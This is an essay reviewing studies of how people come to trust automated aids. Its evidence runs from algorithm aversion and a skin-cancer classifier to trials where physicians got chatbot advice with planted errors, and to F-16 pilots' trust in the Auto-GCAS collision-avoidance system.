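People can also form high expectations of a system without being given a description of it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, using an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

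However, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. People may excuse an error if they hear a good reason for it, which is a mistake when the aid makes too many errors. Knowing why an aid fails also does not necessarily help people recognize when it has failed. Beggiato's correct description identified situations for drivers to watch for, and they did. If a student learns why an aid goes wrong but still cannot tell from a slide whether it has, the explanation can affect only how much she trusts the aid overall.

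Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a similar reaction to forecasting models in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants played the part of business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Those who saw or made forecasts also learned the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

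People who had seen the model's forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The model was more accurate in all five studies, so avoiding it cost people money. The effect remained in one study where the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. They compare a driver who excuses her own bad choice of route with one who stops trusting a navigation system for making the same choice.

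Fifteen forecasts are a small sample for judging which forecaster is better. Suppose the model comes within five percentiles 20% of the time and a person does so 15% of the time. After 15 forecasts each, there is about a 45% chance that the model will have made no more forecasts that close than the person. Some participants may therefore have rejected the model because its advantage was hard to see. That explanation does not apply to those who did see the advantage, or to those who saw only the model's errors and then preferred their own untested judgement.

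Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary what people expected of the model, so their studies do not test whether people expect machines to be perfect. This idea, the perfect automation schema, would explain the results, and the studies are often taken as evidence for it. In the first study, all participants were told that the model was sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts. To show whether this praise made errors reduce trust more, the study would have needed a group given a more modest description. Beggiato's experiment had far fewer participants but is a better test of that idea because it varied the description.

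Later work has narrowed the finding. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report three more studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In the 2015 admissions study, participants had to choose whether to use the algorithm for all ten forecasts or none. In *When Algorithms Err*, giving people control over how they used predictions also removed the effect of when an error occurred. People may object less to a machine's errors than to having no way of correcting them. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared human and machine partners in a simulated plant and found that trust fell quickly in both.

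*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) repeated part of the result in an experiment with generative AI, finding that people who saw more errors used the tool less. The researchers had also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. Task difficulty made no significant difference to reliance, though it did affect how well people expected the tool to perform. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of difficulty was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps people who follow the subject already know that these tools can fail at simple things and are not surprised when they do, just as drivers who had read about a limit of cruise control were not surprised by it.

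Promises about which errors a system will avoid also affect how people judge it. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues with a tool that detected meeting requests and was right only half the time. People who expected it to avoid false alarms rated its accuracy lower, and accepted it less, than people who expected it to avoid missing requests. This may be because users see every false alarm but have to search their own messages to find a request the tool missed, so they can more easily tell when a promise to avoid false alarms is broken.

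### Five introductions to a skin-cancer classifier

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 participants, a representative sample of UK adults, to judge the output of an AI system that classifies skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants saw a picture of the lesion, a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, but never learned the correct diagnosis. In driving and forecasting experiments, by contrast, people usually find out when the machine has failed.

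All participants read about the benefits and risks of medical AI, the system's overall accuracy and the usual signs of skin cancer. One group then started without seeing any examples. The other four groups each saw two examples, and one of these groups also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions, from 0 to 1 |
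|---|---|
| No examples | 0.67 |
| Two confident predictions | 0.70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 0.71 |
| One of each | 0.71 |
| One of each, plus the demonstration of limits | 0.73 |

Only the difference between the lowest and the highest figure was significant. People who had seen the system's weakness trusted its predictions slightly more than people who had seen no examples. Perhaps they gave the developers credit for candour, or more material of any kind makes a system seem more familiar. Ventura and colleagues found no difference between the groups on a trust questionnaire at the end, after adjusting for how trusting people had been beforehand.

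To measure calibration, the researchers compared people's ratings with six benchmarks, such as the share of correct predictions among the cases each person saw. The group that saw the limits differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. No other introduction affected the calibration of trust, so the evidence for an effect is strongest for disclosing limits. But the group that saw the limits had also seen examples, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the limits. The fair comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration of limits, and the gap in trust between those two groups was only 0.02, which is well within chance.

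The choice of cases seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five sets of 15 and showed each participant one set. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust matched performance, and the introduction added about 3%. They take this as a sign that participants picked up on how good the predictions were.

Much of the 31% may come from how they measured calibration. Suppose everyone reports a trust of 0.70 whatever they see, and the system is right 60% of the time in one set, 70% in another and 90% in a third. Their trust will be off by 0.10, 0 and 0.20. The set then explains all the variation in calibration, although nobody has noticed how accurate the system is. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings and the introduction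 a further 5.4%, so the two had about equal influence.

The experiment found no evidence that calibration improved with practice, but its evidence concerns changes in trust, because Ventura and colleagues could not get reliable results from a model of calibration over time. Trust fell by about 0.002 per case, and this trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. Participants had little to learn from, since they could see when a prediction had a low reliability score but not whether it was wrong. Without that feedback, the plain Beta model would predict no change in their trust.

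### Why warnings work in some experiments and not in others

A warning can protect trust from a failure only if people recognize the failure. Beggiato's drivers noticed when the cruise control could not cope, and those who had read about the problem could connect it to what they had read. Participants in the skin-cancer experiment had no way to recognize a failure. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether disclosure would help patients who later hear from a doctor that the system was wrong. They are more relevant to apps that people use once or twice without ever having a diagnosis checked.

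It also matters whether the warning specifies which outputs to doubt. A general notice that the aid makes mistakes could lead the plant operator to reject its advice more or less at random, including correct diagnoses. If the notice said that the aid was weak on rare faults, she would know when to rely on her own judgement. The demonstration in the skin-cancer experiment was specific about the cause of errors, but participants could not have told from a single picture whether rotating it slightly would have changed the prediction.

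Experiments with AI assistants now cover the same range. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists, among others, one that showed medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, one that described the kinds of case in which an AI tends to fail, and one that drew attention to particular passages of its output. The plant example suggests that the standard warning should improve decisions the least, even if it lowers trust as much as the others.

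Specific information can also backfire. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether an exercise in debugging an AI system, meant to help people estimate its performance, would lead them to rely on it more appropriately. The results did not show that it did. The researchers warn that showing people a system's weaknesses may anchor them on a low opinion of it, so that they rely on it too little, especially if they also overestimate themselves. Beggiato's drivers recovered from excessive warnings because they had three long drives in which to see the cruise control work, a chance that users would not get if a warning put them off using an aid at all.

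A study's findings also depend on how long it follows people. In a project for the tractor maker Deere & Company, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009, *Understanding Technology Acceptance*) tested younger and older adults with an automated alerting system in a simulated warehouse. Small differences in how they described the system changed how much people depended on it. The effect lasted through some failures and successes, then disappeared as people began to judge the system by the errors it made when it raised an alarm. A study that covered only early use or only experienced users would have missed this change.

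In Beggiato's experiment the effect of a misleading description grew over six weeks, which seems to contradict Mayer and colleagues' finding. But Mayer and colleagues measured what people did, while the gap that grew in Beggiato's experiment was in the trust and acceptance drivers reported. The drivers' behaviour did converge, because those given the idealized description learned after one encounter when to watch the road. Experience may correct how people use a system faster than it corrects their opinion of it. This matters most where people are free to stop using the system, as most drivers are with cruise control but a plant operator may not be with a decision aid.

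## Trials of training for air traffic controllers and physicians

Professionals may spend weeks learning to use a new system, which gives trainers time to explain it, demonstrate it and let them practise. In the 2010s, researchers at California State University Long Beach studied student air traffic controllers who were learning to use new automated tools in a simulator. More recently, researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, ran three randomized trials with physicians who had taken a course on AI chatbots. Most of these studies show how people behave after training, and only a few trials elsewhere compare trained people with untrained people.

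### Training students to trust

The controllers' tools were part of NextGen, the US Federal Aviation Administration's programme for modernizing air traffic control. One, Data Comm, sends instructions to an aircraft as digital messages instead of by radio. Another warns the controller when two aircraft are on course to come too close, and a third checks a proposed new route for such conflicts. The tools worked only with aircraft that had NextGen equipment, so students also had to learn to spot conflicts on the radar screen and give instructions by voice.

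Higham, Vu and colleagues (2013) studied students who had completed a course in trusting the tools. The Long Beach research centre reported that scenarios in which every aircraft was equipped received lower ratings for workload, but also for situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening in the airspace). Because these ratings compare different kinds of traffic, they reflect the effect of the tools, not the course.

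Miramontes, Tesoro and colleagues (2015) later found that students trained to trust the automation managed traffic more efficiently early on. Encouragement alone could produce that benefit, because students who doubt a reliable tool lose time repeating its work by hand. If the other students later caught up by using the tools, the training saved time but taught nothing that students wouldn't have learned through ordinary practice.

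Efficiency is also weak evidence of whether students knew when to distrust a tool. Battiste, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Early Training with Automation Tools*, describe a Long Beach course in which the conflict alert covered only pairs where both aircraft had the equipment. When an equipped aircraft was in conflict with an unequipped one, the student by design saw no alert. A student who trusted the alert for all traffic would therefore make omission errors. Researchers would have to count the conflicts that students missed to find out whether a course in trust prevents or encourages such errors. Ideally, they would also stage some real failures, as the Berlin researchers did.

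The Conversation's *How much should air traffic controllers trust new flight management systems*, written by a researcher who followed students through a 16-week course, gives some evidence that trust has drawbacks. The students' trust in the tools rose during the course. By the final exam, the more trusting students were less aware of what was happening in heavy traffic. They were also less likely to move two aircraft apart when the software indicated that the distance was safe but they disagreed. The researcher considers this appropriate reliance, and it is when the software is right, but students with this habit would also fail to step in when the software was wrong.

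These are correlations, and students may have trusted the tools more because they struggled to follow the traffic. The researcher recommends that training also make students aware of the risk of trusting the tools too much.

### An early preference that faded

Battiste and colleagues asked whether students come to depend on whatever they learn first. Their 24 students took a 16-week course. For the first eight weeks, one group practised with traffic in which 75% of aircraft had NextGen equipment, while the other group practised with traffic in which 25% or none had it. Both groups then practised with an even mix. In the midterm and final exams, the researchers recorded how often students gave altitude instructions by voice instead of Data Comm.

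| Early practice with the tools | Given by voice at midterm | Given by voice at the final |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 56% | 55% |
| A lot | 42% | 59% |

Early practice made students more likely to use Data Comm at the midterm, but by the final exam both groups mildly preferred voice. (Half of the aircraft in these exams were equipped, so a student with no preference would have used voice about half the time.) Battiste and colleagues think voice is faster once students have mastered it, because Data Comm requires them to work through menus. Pilots also repeat a spoken instruction back immediately. One advantage of Data Comm is that it automatically returns an aircraft to its route after a detour.

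There is only weak evidence that voice was better than Data Comm. Students who gave more altitude instructions by voice handed aircraft to the next controller somewhat sooner, but the correlation was small (−0.25) and not significant. Faster learners also used voice more, so the correlation may reflect their skill. If voice was better, the students who dropped Data Comm were right to rely on it less, and a trainer who judged the course by how much they used the new tool would have wrongly called it a failure.

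The change also does not necessarily mean that students trusted Data Comm less. They could have found it slow and still believed that it would deliver every message correctly.

Early practice may affect skill more than preference. Battiste and colleagues describe an experiment by Vu and colleagues in which some students learned the manual method first and others learned both methods from the start. Practice with both led to more efficient traffic management, mainly among the weaker students.

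### What a chatbot added for trained physicians

The Lahore physicians received much more training than most medical users of AI. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a review of AI systems in cancer care, found that most projects gave users little or no formal training, and one showed trainee surgeons a one-minute video. Physicians in the first Lahore trial took 20 hours of structured training, including how to recognize the AI's errors, according to LUMS, the university that led the research.

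That trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. It randomly assigned 60 physicians trained in using large language models to work with either conventional resources alone or the chatbot GPT-4o as well. They had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. According to the trial plan, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points on each case for naming three possible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, choosing one and proposing next steps.

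Among the 58 who finished, physicians with the chatbot scored 71.4% on average and the others scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Like the plant operator who overrules a good aid too often, they would have done better on average by submitting its answers. But physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which LUMS says involved warning signs and details of context that the AI seems to have missed. Training in calibrated trust would have to teach physicians to recognize such cases.

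The researchers conclude that their results underline the need for AI education. Their design cannot support this conclusion because both groups had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have gained just as much from the chatbot.

In a US trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of their 50 physicians a chatbot but no course in using it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. The Lahore physicians gained much more, mainly because of their lower unaided scores rather than the course. Physicians without a chatbot scored 43% in Lahore and 74% in the US, while those with one had similar scores in the two trials (71% and 76%).

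The US physicians also scored about 14 points lower than the chatbot did on its own. The trained physicians in Lahore scored 11.5 points lower, so they left nearly as much of the chatbot's ability unused. This comparison is rough because the trials had different physicians and time limits, and perhaps cases of different difficulty.

### Errors planted in the advice

The second Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Between June and August 2025, it enrolled 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. These were unaltered for 22 physicians, while for the other 22 the researchers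 had inserted errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

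These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered raw scores by about 23 points per affected case, or 28 after adjustment. If the errors also harmed only the 70% of physicians who consulted the chatbot, those physicians lost 33 to 40 points per affected case. The groups may not have done equally well on the three shared cases, since a physician who caught an error could have become wary of good advice too.

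The trial cannot show whether training reduced or increased the 14-point loss, because its plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), specified training for every physician and randomized only the errors. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points from the same errors, the training prevented more than half of the harm. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost five, it made things worse, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the chatbot. Measuring the effect of training would have required four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each randomized to accurate or flawed advice.

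What the trial does establish is that errors still do considerable harm after 20 hours of training.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source impairs diagnosis. (Rodman was also one of the researchers on the US trial.) On this view, the same errors in a colleague's referral letter might have lowered scores just as much. The trial did not make this comparison, so it cannot show that physicians are more easily misled by machines than by other sources. If the source makes no difference, practice in checking any diagnosis against the patient's symptoms might protect physicians better than lessons about how language models work.

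A lower score also does not prove automation bias. Some physicians may have examined the case themselves, found it ambiguous and reasonably given weight to a source that is usually good. They had no reason to expect errors in half the cases. Unlike the Berlin logs, diagnostic scores do not record which evidence people looked at before accepting the advice.

Medical experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very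 experienced ones. Knowledge of mammograms may help people resist a machine's errors even without training on the machine, although experienced radiologists also differ from beginners in other ways.

### A traffic light beside the advice

In the third Lahore trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians as they made decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports results for 72 physicians, who needed at least ten hours of structured chatbot training to enter the trial. Each physician worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

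Everyone had again taken the course, and the trial randomised only who received two further cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light and based on the average of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

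The same physicians received both cues, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The rating for each case probably had the larger effect, because only it indicated which recommendations to doubt. A high benchmark figure could have misled physicians, since half of the recommendations were wrong.

The light also gave physicians information that the control group did not have, so their higher scores do not mean that they had become better judges of ChatGPT. They may have learned to rely on the light, in which case the benefit depends on how often the other models catch real errors. Those models may easily spot errors that researchers plant in an answer but miss some that ChatGPT makes on its own, because models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong answer could then make a physician more confident in it.

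### Comparing training with no training

None of the three Lahore trials randomized the training itself. An experiment with management consultants did, but it taught them how to use a chatbot, not when to doubt it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on this 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering, which means wording requests to a chatbot effectively. About half of the consultants developed ideas for new products, which GPT-4 did well. The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

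| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work on the suitable tasks | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct answers to the unsuitable problem | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on the unsuitable problem | 38 | 31 | 26 |

The overview slightly improved the consultants' work on the suitable tasks. On the unsuitable problem, consultants who had received it were right 11 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. That gap could be due to chance (the published averages imply a p-value of about 0.07), but the consultants with the overview also finished almost five minutes sooner, which is harder to attribute to chance. They may have become more fluent with the tool and checked its answers less. Their wrong answers were probably no easier for a manager to catch, since evaluators rated the coherence of this group's work highest.

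This is the clearest evidence that training can raise acceptance and performance on some tasks while making reliance worse on others. The model is now old, and newer ones would solve many problems it could not. The risk remains wherever a tool fails without the user noticing, because advice on getting more from a tool doesn't help users recognize those failures.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop that taught French pupils aged about 13 to 15 to check a chatbot's answers as well as use it. They compared 76 pupils who attended with 40 who did not. Those who attended learned how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot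 to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Nobody told the pupils that three of the prompts lacked important information, which made a poor answer likely.

| Behaviour | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted fewer incomplete prompts, but also slightly fewer complete ones. The difference between these two effects was not significant, so the workshop may have made them warier of every suggestion. Their judgements of whether the chatbot was right are better evidence of calibration, because they followed the quality of the prompt more closely than other pupils' judgements did. Their final scores were also modestly higher.

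Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less motivated than the rest, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. Two days is also too short to show whether the habits last. Still, the test used problems that the workshop had not covered, which made it more demanding than the tests in most of the laboratory studies, where people trained and were tested on the same simulator.

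Another approach is to teach people to judge their own ability, since someone who overrates herself may reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct such misjudgements. Overall, the tutorial made no significant difference to reliance or performance. People who had overestimated themselves appeared to rely on the AI more appropriately afterwards, but those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse.

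Part of this pattern could arise without any tutorial. Some people score better than they think on a first set of tasks because they were lucky, and their scores will tend to fall on the next set. Scores will likewise tend to rise among people who did worse than they thought because of bad luck. Comparing the same people before and after the tutorial cannot separate these changes from the effect of the teaching.

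It is easier to show that a course changes what people report about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than an untrained group (55.2 against 51.4), but no higher on recognizing when an AI was trying to persuade them. Even the higher literacy score is weak evidence about reliance, because in Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI did not reliably predict who would question the chatbot.

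## Field studies of pilots and rail signallers

Fighter pilots and railway signallers use automation whose mistakes can kill people, whereas nobody was harmed when a student or physician in the training trials trusted wrong advice. Many pilots and signallers also use the same system for years. Researchers who study them at work cannot stage failures or give half of them a worse system, so they ask them why they trust the automation or watch them use it.

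### Taking control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, steers an F-16 fighter away from the ground just before it would crash. Engineers designed it for pilots who are disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious after a hard manoeuvre. The system locates the aircraft on a stored map of the terrain and compares its projected flight path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

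Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, trace the 30-year development of Auto-GCAS. The first version, in 1984, used a radar altimeter and covered only a limited range of flight conditions. Engineers switched to a digital terrain map in the early 1990s, but the system had no dedicated test programme until 1998. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A study for the Pentagon's safety council then found that ground warning systems had not lowered the rate of crashes into the ground, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, reports that the Air Force introduced the system across the fleet in September 2014.

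Because pilots can switch the system off, its designers put doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. This order makes sense even if the only goal is to save lives. If a system could prevent 98% of crashes but 30% of pilots switched it off, it would prevent about 69% of them, fewer than a system that could prevent only 90% but that every pilot left on.

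### The nuisance budget

Older systems warned pilots but left them to recover the aircraft themselves, and gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off. To find out how late an automatic recovery would have to start for pilots to accept it, the developers ran flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. These tests measured time, whereas previous designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground.

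Pilots regarded an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. Engineers call this 1.5-second interval the nuisance budget. An F-16 flying at 450 knots covers about 350 metres in that time.

If a recovery starts three seconds before the last moment when the aircraft can still avoid the ground, it will succeed but interrupt a pilot who still feels safe. If it starts one second before, it will succeed without annoying the pilot. If it starts a fifth of a second after, the aircraft will hit the ground. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond reliably to a warning, so a warning early enough to prevent a crash has to come before the pilot sees any reason for it. Niedober and colleagues conclude that only an automatic recovery could avoid being a nuisance.

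The budget also limits how large the errors in the system's calculations can be. Its map, sensors and prediction of the pull-up all contain errors, so it has to start the pull-up early enough to allow for them. If those allowances came to 1.8 seconds, engineers would have to either annoy pilots or accept a greater risk of crashes.

### What the test pilots trusted

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what had shaped their trust in Auto-GCAS. The pilots were 28 to 65 years old, had all flown with the system at least once and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report further results from this group in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

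The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in flight tests, and they were familiar with the manoeuvre, a wings-level 5 g pull-up, because it is consistent with how F-16 pilots train and fly.

These three reasons support different beliefs. A record without false alarms suggests that the system won't interfere with a mission, but not that it will save the pilot's life. Successful recoveries in tests are evidence that it will save the pilot, at least in similar conditions. A familiar manoeuvre makes the aircraft's behaviour easier to predict, but it won't prevent a crash if it starts too late. One engineer whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed made a similar distinction. The engineer was asked to mark on a graph how much pilots trusted the system, and marked two points, one for trust that it would save the aircraft and one for trust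 that it would not interfere.

The interviews cannot show how much each feature contributed, because every pilot had experienced all of them in the same system. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by giving some pilots in a simulator an equally effective but unfamiliar manoeuvre.

Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they had trusted Auto-GCAS before trying it because they thought well of its developers. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. But the researchers heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed was equipped with it. Some pilots believed that they had flown with it when they had used a different system. Pilots who believed the gossip or made this mistake were judging Auto-GCAS partly on how other aircraft and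 systems had performed.

Some pilots said the system would benefit their colleagues but did not mention any benefit to themselves. As in Lee's juice plant experiments, their use of the system may depend on self-confidence as well as trust. A pilot who is certain he will never fly into the ground has little reason to leave the system on, even if he thinks it is reliable.

Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to mark their initial and current trust on a graph against how capable they thought the system was, with a diagonal line representing perfect calibration. The 11 pilots who completed it tended to start well below the line and finish slightly below it. This shows that trust grew, at least as the pilots remembered it, but not that it became calibrated, because the graph relies on each pilot's own opinion of what the system can do. A pilot who greatly overrated the system and trusted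 it accordingly would still put a mark on the line.

Most of the pilots (64%) were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then informs the human. Those with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS preferred the least automation. Experience with the system may have made the others more comfortable with automation, but pilots who disliked the system may also have spent less time working on it. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped to develop and test a system may be biased in its favour.

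Researchers can avoid relying on pilots' memories by tracking trust as it changes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of flight test data, collected between 2021 and 2023, from an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue from these data that a fixed list of influences on trust is not enough, because changes in those influences alter both how much people trust the machine and how much trust they need before they will depend on it. These data also come from a test programme, so they provide little evidence of how ordinary pilots would react.

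### Pilots who have never seen the system act

Once Auto-GCAS was in service, researchers could question pilots who had not helped develop it. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* reports an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots. Their trust was related to their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system and their circumstances, much as Hoff and Bashir's three layers would suggest. Only about 12% of the pilots (roughly 17) had experienced an activation.

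This follows from the nuisance budget. An alert pilot will normally pull up before the system does, so most pilots will never see it act. They can still learn that it rarely interferes. After 300 flights without an unwanted recovery, a pilot can be 95% confident that one happens on fewer than one flight in 100. But those flights don't show whether the system would save him, because he never needed it. If he started out believing that it would work nine times out of ten, he has no reason to change his mind, whatever the true figure is.

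Even the pilots with first-hand experience have very little evidence. Under the plain Beta model, one successful rescue would raise a weakly held estimate from 0.90 to 0.93, although a real rescue would probably affect a pilot's trust far more. Survivors are also a biased sample, because a pilot the system had failed to save would probably have died before the survey.

Most pilots, then, have to rely on other people for evidence that the system saves lives. Lachance reports that the system was credited with its first rescue of an F-16 over Syria in February 2015. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a meeting between the system's testers and a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness in an F-16. On that flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the system detected the coming crash, took over and rolled the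 aircraft upright.

Such stories are better evidence than a vendor's demonstration, because fatal crashes become known too. A pilot could work out how often the system succeeds when needed if he heard about every rescue and every crash, and knew whether each crashed aircraft had the system and whether it was on. The rumours among the test pilots were wrong about this last point.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study of the system in service. They found that pilots generally received it well, and that its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, influenced their trust. The researchers were surprised that pilots said activations had not damaged the system's reputation. Test pilots had cared about false alarms more than anything else, so each activation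 might have been expected to cause complaints. Perhaps pilots thought most activations were justified, or activations were too rare to matter.

Pilots also tended to blame the system's faults on hardware. This may protect trust in much the same way as the accurate description in Beggiato's cruise control experiment, by changing what people count as a failure of the system. Blaming a faulty sensor is reasonable when a pilot is judging the design. But a pilot in the air depends on both hardware and software, so a known sensor fault should lower the pilot's trust in that aircraft until someone repairs the sensor.

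Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots trusted the system appropriately. Their interviews support this, since the pilots described the system's limits correctly and remained sceptical. But interviews cannot show that a pilot's trust matches the system's chance of saving him, because neither he nor the interviewer has seen it operate often enough to know that chance.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* analysed survey data from 142 F-16 pilots to explain their use of the system. Pilots who considered it useful were much more likely to use it. Ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness, which is unsurprising for a system that acts without pilot input. The data come from a single survey, so pilots may use the system because they find it useful or call it useful because they already use it. The results also concern acceptance and don't show whether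 pilots' trust was justified, since a pilot who trusted the system far too much would also have rated it useful and left it on.

### Whether protection encourages riskier flying

Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system would change how pilots fly, although designers had assumed it would not. Two of the three had long experience with the system and had been able to watch others use it. One pilot reported flying lower, and feeling more comfortable about it, because of the system.

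Much of the debate concerned a display of two arrowheads that move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the ground and meet when the automatic recovery begins. The display helps pilots anticipate the recovery or pull up before it starts, but it could also help them fly as close to the ground as the system allows. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the display could change how operational pilots fly.

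Only a large change in pilots' behaviour would cancel out the system's benefit. If the system prevents 98% of the crashes that would otherwise happen, pilots would have to get into such situations 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. If it prevents 80%, five times as often would be enough. Designers expected it to prevent at most 98%, based on past accidents in which nearly all the pilots were flying without such protection. Pilots who deliberately fly lower may get into situations that those accidents did not include, which the system may handle less well.

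A pilot with calibrated trust might reasonably fly lower than before if a mission requires low flight and the system makes it safer. He trusts the system too much if he takes risks that it cannot protect him from. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much pilots trust the system, how low they fly, and how often the system would fail at that height. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment in which only some of the pilots would see the arrowheads, so that researchers could compare the heights at which the two groups fly.

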